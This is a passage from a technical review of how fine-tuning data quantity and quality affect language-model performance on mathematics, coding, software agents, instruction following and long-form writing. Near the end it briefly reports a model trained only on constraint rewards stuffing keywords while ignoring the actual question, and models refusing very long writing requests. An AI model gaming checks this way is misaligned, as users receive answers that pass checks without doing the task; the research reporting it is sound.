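GSM8K's training set is too small to show where accuracy levels off, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more problems and solutions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26.7% with 940 real examples to 50.2% with 7,500, and reached 82.6% with 960,000 synthetic ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, its accuracy rose from 8.4% with 7,500 real examples to 40.6% with 480,000 synthetic ones. Neither curve had clearly flattened. *MathScale* (2024) found nearly logarithmic growth on the same base model up to two million examples.

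These gains do not prove that the model lacked the ability at the start. When Li and colleagues let the model fine-tuned on 7,500 examples answer each GSM8K question 256 times, at least one answer was right for 97.7% of questions. In their 70B model, this measure changed only slightly as the training set grew, while the share of attempts that were correct rose a great deal. They conclude that the extra data mainly made the model more reliable. (A model can sometimes reach the right number by a wrong method, so 97.7% probably overstates what it could really solve.)

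Reliability matters so much because a solution has several steps. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it solves a problem of $s$ steps with probability

$$P_{\text{final}} = p^{\,s}$$

Li and colleagues estimate that $p$, the chance of getting a single step right, rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. On a four-step problem, that raises the chance of a correct answer from 39% to 79%. A model that can already do every step, but not reliably, can therefore still benefit from hundreds of thousands more examples. The formula overestimated accuracy on the longest problems, perhaps because the training data had few of them, and adding more long solutions helped. Calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors, so part of the improvement came from better arithmetic.

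### Scaling laws for fine-tuning loss

Other researchers model the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference answers, instead of accuracy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, with up to millions of examples. For a given model, they fitted

$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

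and the formula predicted most of the results they had held back. Unlike the accuracy formula, it has a limit. The loss approaches a floor $E$ that no amount of data can remove. It comes within $\varepsilon$ of the floor at

$$D^* = \left(\frac{A}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

examples. This number is very sensitive to $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, halving the tolerance takes four times as many examples, but if $\beta$ is 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. Zhang and colleagues found that the scaling depends strongly on the task, so there is no reason to expect one number of examples to be enough for everything.

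*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) cites both LIMA's success and the later gains from more data as what the formula would predict, since the loss falls quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. How much the slower fall matters for a particular use remains in dispute.

*Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) adds a term for what the model learned before fine-tuning:

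$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

The "pre-learned data size" $D_l$ represents pre-training as if the model had already seen some examples of the task. New examples make little difference while $D^{\beta}$ is small compared with $D_l$, and power-law improvement begins only later. A developer who stopped adding examples during the slow early phase could mistake it for saturation.

Newer models still benefit from more data. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples. Tripling the data cut the loss by about 20% on a leasing task and 8% on a security task, and these percentages were nearly the same for all three model sizes. They warn that curves fitted to a few points are unreliable, and they do not offer a single law for post-training.

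Loss is also an imperfect guide to performance. When O'Neill and colleagues repeated the same 5,000 examples, the loss got worse after about two epochs, but a model judge's scores on the task held steady or improved through eight. Counting examples also ignores their length. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) argues that a few long examples and many short ones can give quite different results even with the same total number of tokens.

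### Scores that level off early

Some scores fit the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters separately on chat, mathematics and coding data, using between 1/256 and all of each dataset. Chat ability, as scored by GPT-4 on MT-Bench, appeared with roughly 1,000 conversations and improved only slowly after that. Mathematics kept improving with more data at every model size.

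Coding accuracy rose steadily with more examples only on the 33B model and was irregular on the two smaller ones. Dong and colleagues suggest that their coding examples did not resemble the test closely enough for small models to benefit. A similar mismatch might explain the flat coding curve on Llama 3 8B, though nobody has tested this.

Fine-tuning on more examples can even worsen a model's factual knowledge. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did best after 240 examples, and further data often lowered their scores. Kirstain and colleagues similarly found that a larger training set did not help with open questions that require recall.

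A model's pre-training data also affects how its accuracy grows with the number of examples. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Llama models depended heavily on the amount of mathematics data, while Qwen models did about equally well with small and large samples. Qwen saturated sooner in science than in other subjects, which the paper attributes to a lack of relevant pre-training.

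All these curves also measure one skill at a time, and training on one skill can damage another. When Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B only on mathematics, it scored 49.1% on GSM8K but just 2.53 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Training only on chat gave 11.1% on GSM8K and 5.88 on MT-Bench. A mixture of all three full datasets scored 47.5% and 5.76, nearly matching the better result on each test. A general assistant therefore needs examples of each skill, and the total can be large even if some skills need only a thousand.

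## Mathematics and coding with long reasoning traces

The fine-tuning curves for mathematics mostly came from models that wrote short solutions. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, released in late 2024 and early 2025, did much better on competition problems by writing long reasoning traces. These can run to thousands of tokens as the model tries an approach, checks its work and sometimes starts again. Both companies used large-scale reinforcement learning to produce this behaviour. Early in 2025, two research groups revived the dispute over small datasets by reporting that SFT on about 1,000 traces was enough to elicit the same behaviour in another model.

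### LIMO and s1

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems on which stronger reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, often failed, leaving 817. They gathered solutions from people and from models such as R1, and chose traces that explained the difficult steps at length and included frequent checks of the results.

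For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve. From the rest they sampled 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. They did not require correct answers, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the final set correct. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

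Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant that Alibaba had already released, and both tested it on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and MATH500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH:

| Study | Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| LIMO | LIMO's selected traces | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 |
| LIMO | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 80.6 |
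| LIMO | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 59.2 |
| s1 | None | 0 | 26.7 | 84.0 |
| s1 | s1's selected traces | 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 |
| s1 | Random traces from the pool | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 |
| s1 | The whole pool | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 |

The starting scores differ because the two groups sampled answers differently. Muennighoff's team also used budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes catches a mistake. This raised the AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, which means the model solved two more problems.

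Muennighoff and colleagues attribute these large gains from very little data to pre-training, which exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning that fine-tuning only activates. They compare this explanation to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Ye and colleagues propose a "Less-Is-More Reasoning" hypothesis with two conditions: the model must already have the relevant knowledge, and the examples must show how to use it over a long solution.

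The comparisons with larger datasets are less decisive than they look. NuminaMath's solutions work step by step but are not long traces from a reasoning model, so comparing it with LIMO changes the kind of data as well as the amount. OpenThoughts, which uses traces from R1, is a fairer comparison, and the model trained on it trailed LIMO by only seven points on AIME. In the s1 study, the model trained on the whole pool solved just one more AIME problem than the model trained on the selected 1,000 examples. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the test could easily have missed a substantial benefit from the other 58,000 examples. On MATH500 the interval is only about two and a half points either way, but both models already scored above 92%.

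The same paper also reports a stronger model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Qwen model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Muennighoff's team left open whether training on 1,000 examples could match that result.

### What the student and the teacher already knew

LIMO and s1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already pre-trained on data rich in mathematics and code and then instruction-tuned. Because neither experiment started from a base model, they are not small-data alignment in the strict sense. They show that adding long reasoning to such a model takes little data, but not how much a base model would need to become a good reasoner.

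Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of starting model matters. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and size, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500. They credit the difference to the newer model's better pre-training. This is plausible, although the two models also had different post-training. If they are right, the result supports the claim that abilities come from pre-training but limits the claim that a few examples are enough. They did not try a larger set on the older model, so we don't know how many more examples it would need.

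Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, controlled pre-training directly. They trained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens. One saw no special reasoning data, while for the others such data made up a fifth of the text. After SFT, the model without it averaged 34.5% on mathematics and 7.1% on coding, and doubling its SFT data raised these to 48.1% and 14.6%. But every model that had seen reasoning data in pre-training did better than that with the ordinary amount of SFT. The weakest scored 50.5% and 24.8%, and the best 64.7% and 35.6%. (The benefit of doubling may be overstated, because another table in the paper gives the plain model 42.8% on mathematics after SFT on high-quality traces.)

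Results from small sets of traces also depend on the teacher, the model that wrote the traces. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested the public models with eight attempts per problem. LIMO averaged 53.8% on AIME 2024, close to its published score, but s1 averaged 35.8%, about 20 points below its published score. A follow-up model, s1.1, trained on 1,000 traces from R1 instead of Gemini, averaged 56.3%. This gain of about 20 points is larger than the 13-point advantage of Muennighoff's selected questions over random ones.

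R1 had learned to write such traces through extensive reinforcement learning. The student needs only 1,000 examples partly because R1 had already done the search for good traces. Ye's team sees reinforcement learning as one way of finding good traces, which people could in principle construct directly. Their own dataset relied on R1 both for choosing problems and for writing solutions, so it does not test whether people could do this without reinforcement learning.

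### Harder problems need more traces

An average over 30 problems hides where the extra data helps. Sun and colleagues divided AIME 2024 into four easy problems, ten medium, twelve hard and four extremely hard, according to how well existing models did on them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on between 100 and 20,000 correct traces from R1, drawn from a mixture of mathematical subjects. The last two rows show public models for comparison:

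| Training traces | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 5,000 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 62.9 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |
| About 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 |
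| QwQ-32B, with reinforcement learning | 100.0 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 75.0 |

Fine-tuning on 100 traces made the model worse than it was before. With 500 to 1,000 traces, it nearly mastered the medium problems, and more examples helped little there. This result follows partly from the definition of "medium", which Sun's team used for problems that models fine-tuned on small datasets solved more than half the time. On the hard problems, which are more informative, the model scored 28.4% with 1,000 traces and nearly twice that with 10,000.

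QwQ-32B is the same size as the starting model and also belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, so it gives a rough idea of what full post-training adds. A thousand traces closed about two thirds of the gap between the starting model and QwQ on the whole test, but only about two fifths on the hard problems.

Sun's team describes scores on hard problems as growing with the logarithm of dataset size and levelling off at about 65%. The middle of the curve is flatter than this suggests, since an earlier OpenThinker model trained on 114,000 traces scored 47.9%, the same as a model trained on 5,000. OpenThinker2's higher score may therefore reflect better data as well as more data. On the four extremely hard problems, none of the models in the team's scaling experiment scored above 1%, while QwQ scored 3.1%, R1 9.4%, and a model that could run Python code 25.0%. These limits apply to models from early 2025,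 but they show that adding more examples of the same kind can stop helping while other methods still help.

The failures on hard problems mostly came from unreliable steps. Sun's team split one problem, which asks for a length in a triangle inscribed in a circle, into four sub-questions. LIMO answered the first correctly every time, each of the next two in 87.5% of attempts, and the last in only 25%. Multiplying these rates, as in Li and colleagues' formula, predicts a success rate of about 19% on the full problem. LIMO solved it in 12.5% of attempts, and QwQ in 75%. Given eight tries at each problem, LIMO solved nearly as many problems at least once as R1 did, but R1's average accuracy was 25 points higher. Much of the benefit of extra training is better reliability, as with short solutions.

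Sun's team also tested whether careful selection could replace quantity. They picked about 1,000 traces whose questions most resembled the hard test problems, which a developer could not legitimately do because it requires seeing the test. The model trained on these traces scored 33.6% on those problems, compared with 28.4% for a random set of the same size. Doubling the random set to 2,000 traces raised the score to 38.5% according to the results table, though the paper's text reports a gain of only 7 points. By either figure, doubling the data helped more than selecting it.

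They conclude that careful curation brings only marginal gains. This seems right for the test as a whole, where models trained on 1,000 traces from a single subject all averaged between 51% and 59%. But on the hard problems, the model trained only on calculus scored 18.0% and the one trained only on geometry scored 37.2%, close to the result of doubling the mixed set. Twelve problems are too few to say much about geometry, but the 19-point gap makes it difficult to dismiss the choice of examples.

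### From thousands of traces to millions

Two later studies in 2025 trained 7-billion-parameter models on far more than Sun's 20,000 examples. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with specialised mathematical pre-training. They built seven training sets from R1's answers to mathematics and coding questions, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and accuracy rose across that range.

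A developer can enlarge such a dataset by adding new prompts or by collecting more answers to each prompt. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues fitted the average score $z$ on two AIME tests and two coding tests to the number of prompts $x$ and the number of answers per prompt $y$:

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

The fit gave $a = 4.83$ and $b = 2.64$, which suggests that new prompts mattered more. Because the team first rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread, these constants show how much each factor contributed across these particular datasets, not the gain from one doubling. Seven datasets are also few for a formula with three constants. More answers per prompt clearly helped too. From the sixth dataset to the seventh, the number of prompts hardly changed while the answers per prompt nearly doubled, and the AIME 2025 score rose from 41.3% to 49.3%.

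Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, examined the same choice at a fixed dataset size. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, mostly fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. Using fewer questions with up to 16 answers each worked about as well as using more questions with one answer each. Variety among answers can apparently make up for some lost variety among questions. This helps because good new questions eventually become hard to find, while a teacher model can keep answering the old ones.

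These experiments did not support some common ideas about data quality. Removing answers that failed a check brought no clear benefit, which is consistent with s1's success using a training set in which nearly half the answers were wrong. Mixing questions from many sources gave worse results than using only the best one or two sources. The stronger model was not always the better teacher. Training on traces from QwQ-32B gave an average of 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for traces from R1, although R1 is the stronger model on several benchmarks.

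Guha's team then scaled up the best recipe to 1.2 million examples, of which 850,000 were mathematics, 250,000 code and the rest science. This dataset, OpenThoughts3, was the latest in a series, each used to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.8 |
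| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 64.5 |

The table mixes the effects of more data and better data. The last step added only a fifth more examples but nearly 15 points on AIME 2025, so most of that gain probably came from the improved recipe. In controlled experiments with 316 to 31,600 examples, mathematics and coding scores rose with dataset size under every version of the recipe, and each major improvement to the recipe raised scores at every size.

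Reinforcement learning reduces the advantage of a larger SFT set but does not eliminate it. Two of Liu's models, trained on the fifth and seventh datasets, differed by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 after SFT and by only 1.6 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Even after SFT on 2.2 million examples, the best model gained substantially from the complete reinforcement learning stage, rising from 62.0% to 72.6% on AIME 2024 and from 48.4% to 64.8% on AIME 2025.

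### Coding

LIMO and s1 are weak evidence about coding, because neither study's main results include a programming test. Llama 3 8B's coding accuracy barely rose when its training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples with short answers. But the OpenThinker models, which were trained on long traces, improved from 38.8% to 64.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems graded by running tests, as their coding data grew from 20,000 to 250,000 examples. Their recipe also changed, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement.

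Liu's results are consistent with this. DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, trained from the same base model as Liu's on about 800,000 examples, scored 37.6% on one version of LiveCodeBench. Liu's SFT model, trained on 2.2 million examples, about a million of them for coding, scored 48.8%. That 11-point lead is larger than its 6.5-point lead on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the coding score to 57.2%, and raised the score on a newer set of problems from 43.8% to 52.1%.

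Fine-tuning on a small mathematics set is unlikely to make a model good at coding. When Guha's team fine-tuned a model on 31,600 traces from the best source of mathematics questions, it averaged 58.8% on mathematics tests and 12.4% on coding tests. With the same number of traces from the best source of coding questions, it averaged 47.9% on mathematics and 27.5% on coding. Training on code carried over to mathematics fairly well, and much better than the reverse.

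Reinforcement learning transferred better from mathematics to coding. One stage on mathematics problems alone raised the LiveCodeBench score of Liu's model from 48.8% to 52.1%. The model had already learned from a million coding examples, however, so the mathematics training may have made its existing skills more reliable without teaching it much about programming.

The choice of data source mattered as much for coding as for mathematics, and perhaps more. With datasets of equal size, training on the best source of coding questions gave a score 17.2 points higher than training on the worst. Training on the two best sources gave a coding average of 27.3%, while spreading the same number of examples over sixteen sources gave 20.8%. Someone who tried only a poor source could wrongly conclude that coding does not benefit from more data.

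### Agents that fix software

A contest problem can be solved in a single answer, but a software agent works on an existing project, reading files, running commands, editing code and testing the result, often over dozens of steps. Each training example is a trajectory, the full record of one such attempt. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix real problems reported in open-source projects, and the projects' own tests check the fixes.

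*LIMI* (2025) extends LIMO's argument to agents. Its model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, where GLM-4.5, a strong open model, scored 45.1%. Over a wider group of tests, it averaged 57.2% against GLM-4.5's 43.0%, but that average includes AgencyBench. On seven scores outside AgencyBench, the study's smaller model, LIMI-Air, ranged from 1.2 points below GLM-4.5-Air to 4.2 points above it. A small, well-chosen training set may therefore be very effective for tasks close to its examples but change little elsewhere.

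Research on software repair has mostly found that performance keeps improving with more training examples rather than saturating early. The first sign came from *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (December 2024), which reported steady improvement up to 491 trajectories, the most used in that experiment. In *SWE-smith* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model solved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 500 successful trajectories and 40.2% after fine-tuning on 5,016. LIMA's 1,000 examples would fall near the bottom of that range.

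Models also improved with more training data in later studies. In *Skywork-SWE* (2025), performance rose log-linearly with the number of trajectories. Its 32B model overtook one rival agent at 2,000 trajectories, a second at 6,000 and a third at 8,000. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found steady gains up to 16,639 trajectories, and its 32B model improved faster than its 7B model. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), training on a large collection of real software tasks raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's score from 22.0% to 64.0%.

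All of these models had instruction training first, and they still needed thousands of trajectories. One likely reason is that pre-training text contains plenty of finished code but few records of people finding and fixing faults with these particular tools. Data quality also matters. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* trained models on two earlier datasets under identical conditions. Models trained on SWE-smith's synthetic tasks did slightly worse than those trained on SWE-Gym's real ones, even though SWE-smith is much larger.

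### When fewer examples do as well or better

Adding more data of mixed quality can hurt performance in mathematics. When Akter and colleagues doubled the large, mixed-quality dataset they used to fine-tune one of their models, its mathematics average fell from 28.4% to 23.5%. Coding rose from 10.2% to 11.8% and science from 35.2% to 39.7%, so the overall average hardly changed.

The mixed collection contained many short answers. Keeping only examples longer than 4,096 tokens raised the mathematics average to 61.0%, more than twice the average with the full collection. Adding a few high-quality traces, which enlarged the filtered set by 0.4%, raised mathematics by another 0.7 points and left coding unchanged. The 0.7-point gain is too small to support much of a conclusion, but the filtering result is strong evidence that the kind of example can matter more than the number. That result is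 weaker support for LIMO than it may seem, because the "small-scale" high-quality dataset in this study is OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples.

*Input-Time Scaling* (Huang and Guo, 2025) challenges scaling more directly. Huang and Guo fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 mathematics traces picked at random from OpenThoughts3, with almost no filtering. The model scored 63.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 61.0% and 40.0% for LIMO's curated examples. Adding a short description of an invented persona to every question, in both training and testing, raised the best scores to 76.7% and 70.0%, even when the persona had nothing to do with mathematics. With 15,000 examples, scores were on average about 15% worse than with 1,000.

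Several things other than harm from the extra examples may explain that drop. The paper gives every model 240 weight updates on batches of 48 examples, or 11,520 examples in total. If that applied to the larger run too, the model went through the 1,000 examples more than eleven times but did not finish one pass through the 15,000. Liu's models kept improving until their fifth or sixth pass. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* had also found that repetition helps with long traces when the number of updates is fixed. In addition, most scores for the 32B models come from one attempt at each of 30 problems, and the best score is the highest from 16 combinations of training and test prompts.

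The best recent case for small sets comes from Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*. Their method, SFTProbe, estimates how useful a trace will be before the teacher has written most of it. The teacher first writes only the opening 100 tokens for each question, in which it usually restates the problem. The method then shifts the student's weights $\theta_0$ in a random direction $\hat{u}$, by the distance $\epsilon^\star$ at which the student's average loss stops curving upwards, and measures the loss on those tokens:

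$$d_j = \mathcal{L}_j^{100}\big(\theta_0 + \epsilon^\star \hat{u}\big)$$

A high value of $d_j$ marks question $j$ as difficult, and the method discards the easier group from each source. The teacher then writes 1,000 tokens for each remaining question. The method compares the losses on these partial traces under several shifts, groups traces that behave alike, and samples evenly from the groups. The teacher writes full traces only after this selection, for the chosen questions.

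A model trained on 5,000 mathematics examples chosen this way matched OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on 89,000. With 7,500 examples, it was 2.5% more accurate. Jin and colleagues report that the smaller set reduced computation by a factor of 53. This is good evidence that much of a large, loosely filtered dataset can be redundant.

Part of the saving probably comes from the teacher model. SFTProbe used traces from QwQ-32B, while OpenThinker-7B learned from R1. Guha's team had found that training on QwQ's traces raised mathematics scores by almost seven points over R1's at equal dataset size. OpenThinker-7B was also an early model in its series and scored 29.3% on AIME 2024, while OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples with QwQ's traces, scored 69.0%.

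## Detailed instructions and long texts

A request can be demanding without posing a hard problem. Suppose someone wants a 5,000-word guide to Lisbon with exactly eight sections, no commas, and the word "tram" in every section. The model has to satisfy several constraints at once, write far more than a typical chat answer, and keep avoiding commas through the last page. A model may manage one of these and fail at the others, so researchers test them separately.

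LIMA's training set gives a model little practice at any of them. A fifth of its prompts are wikiHow titles, which are just how-to questions averaging 12 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens, so no response was much longer than 1,500 words.

### Checking constraints with a program

A separate group at Google, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from instructions that a short program can check. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of instruction, such as writing at least a given number of words, repeating a keyword or avoiding commas. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the response to prompt $i$ passes check $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $k_i$ be the number of checks for that prompt. IFEval reports two accuracies over its $N$ prompts:

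$$A_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i} c_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{inst}} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}}{\sum_i k_i}$$

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but satisfied every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. The gap grows quickly as prompts contain more instructions. If a model followed each instruction 84% of the time and its failures were independent, it would satisfy all the instructions in a six-instruction prompt only 35% of the time.

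These are strict scores. A looser version ignores bold markers and an opening or closing line such as "Hope it helps", which can make an otherwise correct answer fail under strict scoring. Neither score measures the quality of the answer.

By mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to the 25 instruction types, and wrote 58 new ones for a harder test, IFBench. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The final version of Olmo 3 Think later did much better.

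Other tests cover what a simple program cannot check. FollowBench adds constraints level by level, including ones on style and situation, and uses a model as the judge (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). InfoBench splits 500 instructions into 2,250 separate questions (*Replay Failures as Successes*, 2025). *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that go against conventions a model learned in training. Most program-checked tests are still in English (*MM-IFEval-Pro*, 2026).

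### Plain questions and constrained instructions

Raghavendra and colleagues' curves for Dolly's plain questions and Conifer's constrained prompts suggest that the type of example matters a great deal. One Conifer prompt asks how to cold-call senior partners in the investment sector, then sets eight requirements, including compliance with financial promotion rules, attention to time zones and a bulleted list. Their fitted curves give these IFEval scores after 5,000 examples:

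| Base model | Dolly | Conifer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 42% |

By the same curves, about 215 Conifer examples improve Llama 3 8B as much as all 15,000 Dolly examples do. The difference may not come from the constraints alone, because Conifer's harder prompts also have better responses.

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets, using either the whole dataset or a tenth of it picked by one of five selection methods. A model judge preferred the models trained on a tenth, which also did better on most benchmarks, but training on the full dataset gave higher IFEval scores in all four combinations of model and dataset. With one dataset, Llama scored 48.8 on IFEval after training on everything and 42.4 after training on the best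 tenth.

Han and Huang conclude that following instructions depends more on the data's coverage than on its quality, which is compatible with the Conifer result. General datasets probably contain some examples with word limits or required formats, and a method that selects for overall usefulness can discard many of them. The study did not test a tenth of the data chosen for its constraints, or a random tenth. The models trained on all the data also received about ten times as many weight updates, which may explain part of their lead.

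### Rewards in place of examples

Good answers to prompts with many constraints are hard to collect. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints each. The best model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen, satisfied every constraint 26% of the time, and Llama 3 8B did so 6% of the time. More than half of the fully correct answers were to prompts with only one constraint. A developer who copies such models' answers will therefore get few correct examples for prompts with several constraints.

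Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids this problem, because the checking program can reward any attempt that succeeds. Pyatkin and colleagues took prompts from a public SFT dataset and attached constraints from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts and no example responses. All the models below started from Llama 3.1 8B:

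| Post-training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Tülu 3 as released | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO, then rewards for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |
| Rewards for constraints only | 88.2 | 54.1 |

Tülu 3's full post-training used very large general datasets, but the model still failed most of IFBench. Training aimed at following constraints helped far more, even though IFBench's constraints were new to the model. The model in the last row had no example answers to learn from, which fits the view that base models already have much of this ability. The result doesn't support using small datasets, though, because the training still took tens of thousands of prompts. This model also wrote a reasoning trace before answering and had a longer output limit, which may explain its lead on IFBench.

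The gains varied by type of instruction. After DPO, Tülu 3 passed 94.2% of IFEval's format checks, but only 7.0% of IFBench's word checks and 13.3% of its sentence checks. Training with rewards raised the word and sentence scores to 48.1% and 36.7%. A model can learn familiar patterns such as titles and lists from examples, but controlling every word or sentence takes more precision.

Models also had trouble with unfamiliar numbers. In one experiment, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20, with similar shifts for other constraints. These models consistently did worse than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better.

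Rewarding a model only for meeting constraints can ruin its answers. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold and ignored the pricing question. Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after this training. Adding a reward model's score to the reward raised the win rate to 31.6, but left the IFBench score at only 30, erasing most of the improvement on new constraints.

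### Why models stopped at 2,000 words

In 2024, models that could read 100,000 tokens rarely wrote more than 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight of them for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. The longest text from each model was about 2,000 words, and some models refused the longest requests.

Bai and colleagues suspected the SFT data. To test this, they took the base model GLM-4-9B and 180,000 chat examples, removed every response above a certain length, and fine-tuned on the rest:

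| Longest response in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ by only about 3,400 examples out of 180,000, so the number of examples cannot explain why the longest output doubled. The base model had also seen much longer texts in pre-training, so it had enough material to imitate. Fine-tuning probably taught it to stop early, because all the fine-tuning examples were short.

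This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, because response length seems to be part of the format that alignment sets. But it also means that a model may not extend a format beyond its examples. If the same pattern holds for LIMA, its answers would rarely be much longer than 1,500 words. Zhou and colleagues could not have seen such a limit in their tests, because they capped every response at 2,048 tokens.

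### Six thousand long examples

Existing models could not write longer examples in a single answer, so Bai and colleagues built a pipeline called AgentWrite. GPT-4o first plans the text paragraph by paragraph, giving each one a main point and a word count. It then writes the paragraphs in order, with the plan and everything written so far in its prompt. This extended GPT-4o's output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Writing the paragraphs in parallel was faster but made the text less coherent.

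The team ran AgentWrite on 6,000 requests that required long answers, half from GLM-4's training data and half from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations. It produced texts of 2,000 to 32,000 words. The team added these to the 180,000 general examples and fine-tuned GLM-4-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the combined data.

Their test, LongBench-Write, has 120 requests with explicit word counts. GPT-4o judges the quality, and a formula compares the actual length $l'$ with the required length $l$:

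$$S_l = \begin{cases} 100 \cdot \max\big(0,\ 1 - (l'/l - 1)/3\big) & \text{if } l' > l \\ 100 \cdot \max\big(0,\ 1 - (l/l' - 1)/2\big) & \text{if } l' \le l \end{cases}$$

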